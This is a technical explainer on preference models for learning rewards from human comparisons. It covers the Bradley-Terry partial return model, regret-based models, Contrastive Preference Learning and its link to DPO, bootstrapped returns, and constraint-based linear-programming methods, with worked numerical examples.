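# Regret-based and constraint-based alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model in learning from human feedback

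## How the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains software to act when nobody can write a good formula for what it should do. People compare pairs of behaviours and pick the one they prefer in each. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. This function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and a second algorithm trains the software to collect as much of that reward as possible.

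Learning a reward from people's comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which people are more likely to choose the higher-scoring of two options, and the probability increases with the gap between the scores. In reward learning, a behaviour's score is normally the total reward it collects. Regret-based models instead score a behaviour by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Constraint-based methods don't model the probability of each choice, and treat every comparison as an inequality that the reward must satisfy.

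### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Its states are the situations a system can be in, such as a delivery robot's position on a warehouse floor divided into squares. Its actions are the choices available in each state, such as rolling one square north. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. For example, a robot that tries to go north on a wet patch may slide east one time in ten. The reward function gives each step a number, such as −1 for every move until the robot reaches its charging dock, where the rewards stop.

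A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "take the shortest route to the dock". A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state. Many problems also make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 8.1. The robot's problem needs no discounting, because its trips end.

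The optimal value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward when every decision is the best one. On a dry floor, a robot three squares from the dock is in a state with an optimal value of −3. The optimal advantage of an action is its expected total reward minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is never positive. Rolling toward the dock has an optimal advantage of 0. Rolling away earns a reward of −1 and leaves the robot four squares from the dock, for a total of −5 instead of −3, so its optimal advantage is −2.

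### From clips to a loss

All of this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. They instead asked people to compare behaviours. In some domains, people found this easier than giving numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

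Their procedure has become the standard one. Three processes run side by side:

1. The current policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward estimate predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of segments, short stretches of states and actions in order, out of the recordings and shows them to a person as clips one or two seconds long. The person picks one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
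3. A neural network adjusts the reward estimate to fit all the comparisons so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and each experiment with real people used between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

The third process needs a preference model, a rule that gives the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another under a given reward function. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the partial returns of the two segments, meaning the sums of the rewards inside each. Then the Bradley-Terry model with partial returns as scores, or partial return model for short, is

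$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The right-hand expression is the logistic function of the gap $R_1-R_2$. It equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of the sum, which in effect treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip.

Suppose the current reward estimate gives the first segment a partial return of 3 and the second a partial return of 1. The gap is 2, and logistic(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the first segment 88% of the time. To see how well that prediction did, the algorithm computes the cross-entropy loss:

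$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P(\text{first preferred}) + \mu_2 \ln P(\text{second preferred})\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the rater chose the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 0 and $\mu_2$ is 1 if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. If the rater chose the first, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If they chose the second, it is about 2.13. The algorithm adds up these losses over all the comparisons and adjusts the reward estimate to reduce the total. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus $\mu_1$, or −0.12 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the surprising one, so the surprising answer has about seven times as much effect on the reward update.

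Suppose many raters see this same pair and 73% choose the first segment. The total loss is lowest when the gap is about 1, not 2. The model estimates the size of a reward difference from how often people disagree, and the logistic curve alone determines how one converts to the other. If the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data alone don't limit its size.

The formula uses only the difference between the two partial returns. Returns of 103 and 101 predict exactly the same choices as 3 and 1, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero partly for this reason. Doubling all the rewards, however, raises the predicted probability of choosing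 the segment with the higher return from 0.88 to 0.98, so the scale of the rewards also measures how consistent the rater is.

### From roast pork to language models

Ralph Bradley came to the problem through food. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that people judge tastes and smells more easily a few samples at a time, before their senses tire. The 1952 paper that gave the model its name, by Bradley and Milton Terry, analysed how two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Each diet received a positive "worth", and the probability of choosing one diet over another was its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If each diet's score is the logarithm of its worth, this gives the logistic formula above. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reached the same model in the late 1920s while working on chess tournaments.

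The model is useful because it can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, none of them between the third and fourth versions. The fitted worths of those two versions, 0.229 and 0.143, still predict that 62% of people would choose the third over the fourth. In his long experience with food and consumer data, the model usually fitted well, and when it failed, the reason was often that one item had a characteristic the others lacked. That record may not carry over to segments of behaviour, because each segment has a start state and an end state, and two segments may differ a good deal in both.

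The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the formula a more general footing with his Choice Axiom of 1959, the most influential of about two dozen derivations collected in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer, and therefore that every option has a worth. Together with earlier work by Roger Shepard, it became the Luce-Shepard choice rule, a common model of choice in economics and psychology. Under this rule, people who favour A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1 must favour A over C by exactly 6 to 1. The derivations show which principles lead to the model, but whether people watching a robot obey those principles has to be tested empirically.

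Christiano and colleagues applied the choice rule to segments of behaviour and compared the learned reward to chess players' Elo ratings, where a difference in points predicts who will win. Developers then applied the method to language models, with the prompt as context and a whole response replacing the segment. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the usual pipeline, in which developers fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, and then train the language model to score highly under that reward while staying close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model, but its loss also comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues say the Bradley-Terry model is still the predominant approach.

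They also prove that when people do not choose as the formula predicts, minimising the loss yields the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard statistical distance) averaged over the pairs in the data. So the fitting procedure will produce a reward even where no reward fits well, and that reward depends in part on which pairs people saw.

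### Two assumptions in one formula

Bradley separates each item's "merit" from the curve that converts the difference between two merits into a probability. A logistic curve gives the Bradley-Terry model, while a normal curve gives the rival model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in applications, including a test of typewriter carbon papers, so the choice between these two curves rarely matters much.

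The partial return model therefore makes two assumptions that can be changed independently. The assumption about the score is that people compare the reward collected inside each segment. The assumption about errors is that the chance of a wrong pick shrinks along a logistic curve as the gap between scores widens. Christiano and colleagues changed only the second. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious. In the worked case, this lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.84, and the probability cannot exceed 0.95 however large the gap.

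The regret model scores a segment by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones, rather than by its partial return. Consider the warehouse robot again, with one segment in which it makes two moves toward the dock and another in which it makes two moves away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one, which is implausible for anyone who knows where the robot is supposed to go. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), who proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, noted that nearly all recent work in the field, including the work on language models, assumed partial return. Their model keeps the Luce-Shepard assumption about errors.

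Constraint-based methods usually do the reverse, keeping the summed rewards but dropping the error curve. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add up the rewards in each segment, but from a rater's choice of the first they conclude only that $R_1$ should be at least as large as $R_2$, with some slack for mistakes. Gaps of 2 and 0.02 both satisfy this. They do use an error curve to analyse how well the learned rewards predict new comparisons, but they allow any curve, including the logistic function, that never falls as the gap grows and treats the two segments symmetrically.

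Either error assumption can also work with the same score. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) score each trajectory by a weighted sum of reward features and learn the weights in one of two ways. The first uses the Bradley-Terry loss. The second assumes noiseless preferences, where the rater always picks the option with the better score, and solves for weights that satisfy the resulting inequalities. They suggest the noiseless version for labels from a language model because the Bradley-Terry assumptions were meant to describe humans.

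Neither regret-based nor constraint-based alternatives resolve some of the known failures of the Bradley-Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi point to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any score, including regret, gives each segment a single number under a given reward, and numbers cannot be ordered in a cycle. Writing the cycle as three strict inequalities does not help either, because no reward can satisfy all three.

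### Two meanings of "constraint-based"

In the work of Kim and colleagues, each comparison constrains the reward function by ruling out rewards inconsistent with it. Other researchers use similar words to mean a limit on what the policy may do. For example, a warehouse operator might want a robot to finish deliveries quickly while averaging fewer than one collision per hundred trips. This kind of safety constraint caps expected cumulative cost, where cost is a second quantity that the system tracks alongside reward.

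Researchers use comparisons in this second kind of work because people may struggle to specify the cost, just as they struggle to specify a reward. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn the cost from people's judgments about pairs of trajectories. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula with the sign reversed, so that the trajectory with the lower cost is more likely to be chosen. A method can therefore be constraint-based in this sense and still use the error curve that Kim and colleagues reject.

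Comparisons alone can't determine whether a policy stays within a cost limit. Adding 5 to the cost of every trajectory leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, but it can push a policy over the limit. Li and colleagues therefore use data that also labels each trajectory as safe or unsafe, which ties the learned costs to the limit.

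## Judging behaviour by regret

Regret compares what the agent can still achieve after a segment with what it could have achieved at the segment's start, whereas partial return ignores everything that happens after the segment ends.

### Regret when actions have certain results

Write $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value of a state $s$, and $R$ for the partial return of a segment that begins in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$. For tasks in which every action has exactly one possible result, Knox and colleagues define regret as

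$$\text{regret}_d = V^*(s_0) - R - V^*(s_T)$$

where the subscript stands for "deterministic". $V^*(s_0)$ is the best total the agent could have had from the start. $R + V^*(s_T)$ is the best total it can still have, made up of the reward it has already collected and the optimal value of the state it ended in. If every decision was optimal, the two totals are equal and regret is 0. Otherwise regret is positive.

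Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from a goal, so $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. Two steps toward the goal give a partial return of −2 and leave the agent three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2) − (−3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction also give a partial return of −2 but leave the agent seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2) − (−7) = 4. This regret counts the two steps the agent wasted and the two it needs to get back to where it started.

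The regret model replaces each partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula with negated regret:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}$$

The two walks differ in regret by 4, and logistic(4) is about 0.98, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the walk toward the goal. The partial return model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues expect the models to differ in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess, go, soccer or a race to a goal. If only the result of a chess game earns reward, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of 0, even one where a player blunders a queen.

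In some tasks the partial return and regret models favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is already likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the optimal value is 0 for a safe car and −100 for a car that can no longer avoid the crash, and a scrape gives a reward of −5. The partial return is 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second, so the partial return model predicts that 99% of raters will prefer the first. However, the first clip has a regret of 0 − 0 − (−100) = 100. The second starts in a state worth −5, because even the best driving from there would have led to a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5) − 0 = 0.

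If the clip of the car about to crash had run a second longer, it would have included the crash, and the escape would have scored higher under the partial return model too. The end point of a clip matters much less under the regret model, because the optimal value of the last state accounts for what comes next. The two models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The start values are then equal and cancel, the end values are both 0 because no reward follows, and only the difference in partial returns remains.

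### Taking out the luck

The deterministic formula fails when chance affects the result. Knox and colleagues mention buying a lottery ticket as an example of a bad decision that sometimes turns out well. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 one time in a thousand, so buying one loses 1 on average. Not buying has a value of 0 and is the better decision. A buyer who wins ends up 998 ahead, and the deterministic formula gives this buyer a regret of 0 − 998 − 0 = −998, which is far better than the regret of 0 for someone who made the optimal decision.

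To fix this, Knox and colleagues remove the luck from every step. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best decisions from then on. If the step earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it has turned out better than expected by $[r + V^*(s')] - Q^*(s,a)$. For the winning ticket this is 998 − (−1) = 999. Adding the luck back to the deterministic regret of the step gives

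$$[V^*(s) - r - V^*(s')] + [r + V^*(s') - Q^*(s,a)] = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The reward that the step happened to earn and the state it happened to lead to both cancel. What remains is the negated optimal advantage of the action, and the regret of a whole segment is the sum over its steps:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Buying the ticket now has a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1, whether it wins or loses. The regret model therefore predicts that 73% of raters will prefer a clip of someone walking past the kiosk to a clip of someone winning the jackpot. When every action has only one possible result, the luck is always 0 and this formula gives the same answer as the deterministic one. If later rewards count for less, the formula multiplies the term for step $t$ by the discount factor raised to the power $t$.

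### Computing regret while the reward is still changing

Partial return is easy to compute during learning, because it only requires adding up the current reward estimates. Regret also requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which depend on the optimal policy for the reward the algorithm is still learning. Each adjustment to the reward estimate can change the optimal policy, so an exact method would have to solve the planning problem again after every adjustment.

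Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features, which are the amounts of each reward ingredient that a policy can expect to accumulate from a given state onward. Their method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as "hit a roadblock" or "picked up a coin", so that learning the reward means learning the weights. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of policies. Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions and estimated an optimal policy for each.
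2. For each policy, estimate how much of every feature it would accumulate from each state, and from each combination of a state and a first action. This step happens once, before any learning from comparisons.
3. Take the current weights, multiply the accumulated features by them and add up the results. This gives the value of every policy in the set under the current reward estimate. The highest value in a state serves as the estimate of $V^*$, and the highest value for a state and action serves as the estimate of $Q^*$.
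4. Subtract the $Q^*$ estimate from the $V^*$ estimate at every step of a segment and add up the differences to get its regret. The logistic formula converts the regrets of two segments into a predicted probability.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, then go back to step 3, until a stopping rule ends the training.

Suppose there are two features, steps taken and coins collected. From a certain square, one policy in the set goes straight to the goal in 5 steps, and another takes a 9-step detour that collects 3 coins. With weights of −1 per step and 1 per coin, the direct route is worth −5 and the detour −6, so the estimate of $V^*$ is −5. If learning raises the weight of a coin to 2, the detour is worth −3 and becomes the better policy, so the algorithm changes its estimate to −3 without any new planning.

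In practice, step 3 uses an average that gives the highest values the most influence, instead of taking the single highest value. The average changes smoothly with the weights, which standard optimisation tools require.

The set of policies limits how accurate the approximation can be. No policy can do better than the true optimum, so the estimates of $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are never too high. But regret is the difference between the two, so its estimate can be too high or too low. If no policy in the set goes near the coins, the algorithm will misjudge a segment that heads for them, no matter how accurate its weights are.

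Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a good set of policies may be hard to find in complex tasks, and that rewards that are not weighted sums of known features need extra work. Learning was slower than with partial return, and the loss was unstable, so they kept the lowest loss reached during training. They are still optimistic because inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, began with the same problem of repeated planning and has since made a lot of progress on it.

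### Learning the policy directly

A year later, Knox co-wrote *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which avoids the problem. The paper describes the earlier regret-based algorithms as brittle and unsuited to anything more complex than the simple grid worlds in which researchers had tested them. Its method, CPL, learns a policy directly from the comparisons, without estimating a reward.

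The regret model depends on the reward only through the optimal advantages, so one could try training a neural network to output advantages directly. But most functions aren't the optimal advantages of any reward function. For example, the best action in every state must have an advantage of exactly 0, and the comparison loss doesn't force the network's outputs to satisfy this condition.

Hejna and colleagues get around this by working in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then the one that maximises

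$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets how much unpredictability is worth compared with reward. Unlikely actions earn a larger bonus, so the optimal policy doesn't always take the single best action. It spreads its choices, with better actions getting higher probabilities. Brian Ziebart showed in 2010 that these probabilities have an exact relationship to the optimal advantages:

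$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, an action that the optimal policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one that it takes 1% of the time has an advantage of −4.6. Anyone who knows the policy therefore knows the advantages, and the regret model can do without a reward function. Replacing each advantage with the scaled log-probability of the action gives the CPL loss for one comparison:

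$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\text{chosen}}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t) - \sum_{\text{rejected}}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right)$$

For example, two segments might have two steps each, with $\alpha$ = 1 and no discounting. If the current policy gives the actions in the chosen segment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the rejected segment 0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0.30 and 0.06. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.06), or about 0.83, and the loss is 0.18. Training reduces the loss by making the chosen actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. This is supervised learning on recorded behaviour, and it needs no reward model, value estimates or further interaction with the environment.

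The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, which is the condition the advantages have to satisfy. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward function. Their proof uses the policy's scaled log-probabilities as the reward. The quantity to maximise is then the negative of a measure of how far a candidate policy is from the learned one, so it is highest when the two are identical. They also prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model. This result relies on the regret model being identifiable.

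The switch to maximum entropy changes the meaning of regret somewhat. In the original definition, a segment of perfect decisions has a regret of 0 wherever it takes place. If a robot on an open floor has two equally short routes to its dock, the maximum-entropy policy takes each half the time, so either choice has an advantage of −0.69α, though neither is a mistake. A segment with two such choices scores −1.39α. A robot in a narrow corridor, where the only alternative is to turn back, scores close to 0 for going straight ahead. CPL's preference model therefore predicts that people will prefer the corridor segment, while the original regret model predicts indifference. The effect shrinks as α gets smaller relative to the rewards.

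A more practical difficulty with CPL is that many policies can fit limited data equally well. Hejna and colleagues describe a single state with three actions, where raters have compared only the first two and split evenly between them. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these comparisons perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues solve this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5 and $\alpha$ = 1, the first policy has a loss of 0.88 and the second has a loss of 1.43, so training favours the actions in the data.

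### The connection to direct preference optimization

In the usual fine-tuning of language models, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the task then ends. The optimal advantage of a response is therefore its reward minus the optimal value of the prompt. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so this value cancels, and the regret model and the partial return model make the same predictions.

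Developers also want the language model to stay close to a reference model, usually the version from before the preference training. If a penalty for straying from the reference replaces the bonus for unpredictability, the advantage becomes $\alpha\log\left(\pi(a|s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\right)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Writing $a^+$ for the chosen response and $a^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

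$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right)$$

which is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Hejna and colleagues therefore describe DPO as a special case of CPL in which segments are one step long and start in the same state.

Both preference models lead to the same loss here, so DPO's success with single responses doesn't favour either. The difference could matter in conversations with several turns, where an early question from the assistant may receive no reward itself but make a good answer possible later. Hejna and colleagues suggested using CPL for such conversations, but in 2023 they knew of no multi-step preference data for language models. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, training pipelines had still not widely adopted multi-turn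 comparisons (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*).

### What raters would have to know

The regret model assumes that raters tend to prefer an optimal segment to a suboptimal one, which requires them to tell the two apart. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true when raters have less expertise. For example, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can't see that a quiet pawn move has just lost the game. Methods that learn from demonstrations often make a similar assumption, that demonstrators act optimally or nearly so.

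Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider the assumption untenable in many applications, because people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they can't make well themselves. This is a serious problem for the regret model because its logistic curve accounts only for random slips. A rater with a false belief about the task makes the same mistake every time, and more comparisons won't average it out.

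The assumption may still hold well enough in simpler tasks. Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game in which players could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best route from most squares, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. People don't seem to calculate regret when they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to compute regret in the delivery game, then asked them for comparisons in an unfamiliar spaceship game. The training didn't bring their choices any closer to the regret model, and they reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to compute partial return. Yet the choices of people with neither kind of training already fitted the regret model fairly well. The researchers suspect that the training was too tiring, and suggest encouraging quick, intuitive judgments instead. If raters rely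 on intuition, the regret model should work best on tasks where a quick impression of how things are going is usually right.

Under the regret model, raters also judge decisions rather than outcomes. In the lottery example, most people shown a jackpot winner would mark the winner down for buying the ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that raters' training and the interface can influence which they choose. A rater asked which clip they like better may well pick the jackpot, even if they would never advise anyone to buy a ticket.

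CPL also requires knowing the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues concede raters would find difficult to communicate. Knox and colleagues point out that people usually don't discount by a constant factor per step, so any fixed number is an approximation.

### Scoring outcomes instead of decisions

For raters who judge outcomes, Knox and colleagues suggest using the deterministic formula even in tasks that involve chance, since it leaves the luck in. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this as a separate preference model. Its score is the change in expected return:

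$$R + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

Change in expected return is deterministic regret with the sign reversed, so it ranks segments as regret does when every action has one possible result. When outcomes are random, the two can disagree. The winning lottery ticket has a change in expected return of 998 and the losing one −2, while both have a regret of 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out of another at random. One exit has a sheep on it, and hitting it carries a penalty of 50 and ends the trip. A vehicle that takes this gamble when it shouldn't and comes out next to its destination would score well on change in expected return and badly on regret.

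Knox and colleagues also considered a model that drops the start value and scores a segment by its expected return, $R + V^*(s_T)$, because they thought raters might ignore how good the starting position was. This makes no difference when two segments share a start state, but it can reverse the predicted preference when they don't. Suppose each step costs 1 again. An agent that starts two steps from the goal and moves two steps further away has an expected return of −2 − 4 = −6. One that starts ten steps away and moves two steps closer has −2 − 8 = −10. The expected return model favours the first agent because it started closer to the goal, while the regret model favours the second, whose regret is 0 compared with 4 for the first.

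All three scores are special cases of a general model by Knox and colleagues, which gives separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 produce the partial return model, and −1, 1 and 1 produce the deterministic regret model. Dropping the start value corresponds to 0, 1 and 1. A researcher can also fit the weights to people's choices and see which model the fitted weights are closest to.

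### Separating goals from beliefs

Optimal values depend on how the environment really works, which a rater may not know. Marklund and Van Roy therefore replace the optimal value of the last state with the rater's own estimate of what will follow. They call the resulting score the bootstrapped return:

$$R + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, accurate or not. The algorithm learns both the reward and $V$ from the comparisons by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a narrower version in which $V$ is the optimal value function.

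Marklund and Van Roy explain the idea with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a simplified version, the grid is a row of seven squares, the robot starts on square 2, the treasure is on square 7, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows the robot moving one step left to square 1. Clip B shows it moving two steps right to square 4. A rater who understands the row knows that six steps remain after clip A and three after clip B. The bootstrapped returns are −1 − 6 = −7 and −2 − 3 = −5, so this rater chooses B with a probability of 0.88.

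Suppose another rater wrongly believes that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving square 1 on the left reappears on square 7. This rater thinks that only one step remains after clip A. The scores become −1 − 1 = −2 for A and −2 − 3 = −5 for B, and the rater chooses A with a probability of 0.95. Both raters want to reach the treasure quickly. The partial return model predicts a 73% chance of choosing A for either of them, because it does not take their beliefs into account.

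An algorithm makes a more harmful error if it fits the regret model to the mistaken rater's choices but correctly models the row as not wrapping around. It treats the choice of A as evidence that moving left was the better decision. Since moving left doesn't lead to the treasure, the algorithm can only explain the choice by inferring a large reward at the left end of the row. A robot trained on that reward would go to the left end and stay there.

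The bootstrapped return model can explain the same choice with a high value of $V$ at the left end, without changing the reward. Comparisons between segments that end in the same state help separate the reward from $V$, because $V$ cancels and the rater's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward and some $V$ together explain the rater's choices, the reward also expresses the rater's real goals, under certain assumptions about how the rater imagines the future.

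Computing regret requires knowing how the environment works, but this method can learn the reward without that knowledge. However, the algorithm must estimate a second function, and in simulations by Marklund and Van Roy it learned significantly more slowly when the rater's values for different states were further apart. Estimating this function keeps the rater's ideas about strategy out of the learned reward. In their chess example, a person may keep choosing clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The algorithm should attribute those choices to the person's belief about what leads to winning, and assign reward only to the win.

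## Treating comparisons as constraints on the reward

Constraint-based methods use only the sign of the gap between two segments' scores. Each comparison rules out some rewards, and the method must choose among those that remain.

### Half-spaces and the feasible reward set

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward is a weighted sum of two features: the parcels it delivers and the units of battery charge it saves. A rater compares two segments and prefers the one with two more parcels and one unit less charge. Subtracting the rejected segment's features from the preferred segment's gives a difference of (2, −1). If $w_1$ is the weight on parcels and $w_2$ the weight on charge, the preferred segment scores at least as high only when

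$$2w_1 - w_2 \ge 0$$

Each pair of weights is a point on a plane. The line $w_2 = 2w_1$ passes through the origin and divides the plane in two, and the comparison rules out all the points on one side. The remaining side is a half-space. With three features, the boundary is a plane instead of a line, and the same idea extends to any number of features.

In another comparison, the rater prefers a segment with one parcel fewer and one more unit of charge. The difference is (−1, 1), so $w_2$ must be at least as large as $w_1$. Doubling both weights affects neither inequality, so only their ratio matters and we can fix their sum at 1. The comparison that favoured parcels then requires $w_1$ to be at least 1/3, and the one that favoured charge requires it to be at most 1/2, so a unit of charge is worth between one and two parcels.

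The feasible reward set contains all the weights that satisfy every comparison so far. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, obtain it by intersecting the half-spaces from all the answers. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible weight vectors is also feasible. Standard algorithms can efficiently search a convex set like this, or prove that it is empty, even with many features and thousands of comparisons. The approach doesn't depend on hand-picked features. Kim and colleagues give every state-action pair its own reward, and use the discounted count of each pair in a segment as that segment's features.

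Regret doesn't fit this geometry as well, because it depends on optimal values, and an optimal value is the highest of many weighted sums, one for each policy. Suppose two clips start in the same state and show the same deliveries and the same use of charge. After clip A, the robot can deliver five parcels or save five units of charge, but not both. After clip B, it will deliver three parcels and save three units. With weights that sum to 1, the optimal value is five times the larger weight at the end of clip A and 3 at the end of clip B. A rater who always picks the clip with less regret will pick A only if $w_1$ is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. Both 0.3 and 0.7 are feasible but their average is not, so no set of linear inequalities on the weights can describe the feasible set.

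### Margins and bounds

A linear program is a problem whose conditions are all linear equations or inequalities and whose goal, if it has one, is to maximize or minimize a linear quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use one in EARS, their method for specifying rewards without sampling from the environment. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, first agree on a short list of features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The software then generates pairs of imagined trajectories, each just a list of feature totals, and a labeller compares them. Some of these trajectories may be physically impossible.

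Write $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ for the feature totals of the two trajectories in a comparison. The program looks for weights $w$ that satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
w\cdot(\Phi_1-\Phi_2) &\ge \epsilon && \text{if the labeller prefers the first}\\
w\cdot(\Phi_1-\Phi_2) &\le -\epsilon && \text{if the labeller prefers the second}\\
w\cdot(\Phi_1-\Phi_2) &= 0 && \text{if the labeller calls them equal}\\
\|w\|_1 &\le B
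\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive margin, and $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, may not exceed $B$. In practice, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, keep each weight between −1 and 1, and rescale the solution so that $\|w\|_1 = 1$.

Without a margin, weights of zero satisfy every comparison. The margin has no effect unless the weights are also bounded, because any weights that get every comparison strictly right can be scaled up until all the gaps exceed $\epsilon$. When the robot's weights sum to 1, a margin of 0.1 narrows the range for $w_1$ from 0.333–0.5 to 0.367–0.45. A margin of 0.2 leaves only $w_1 = 0.4$, and no weights satisfy a larger one. The margin in EARS is too small to affect the range noticeably.

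In the condition for when the second trajectory is preferred, the paper prints $\le \epsilon$ instead of $\le -\epsilon$. This is probably a typo, since its appendix describes $\epsilon$ as the tolerance that makes each preference inequality strict, which requires the minus sign. As printed, the condition would let the rejected trajectory score slightly higher than the preferred one. If the labeller preferred the second trajectory in every pair, weights of zero would also satisfy the whole program. Always subtracting the rejected trajectory from the preferred one, as in the robot example, avoids this problem because every inequality then has the same direction.

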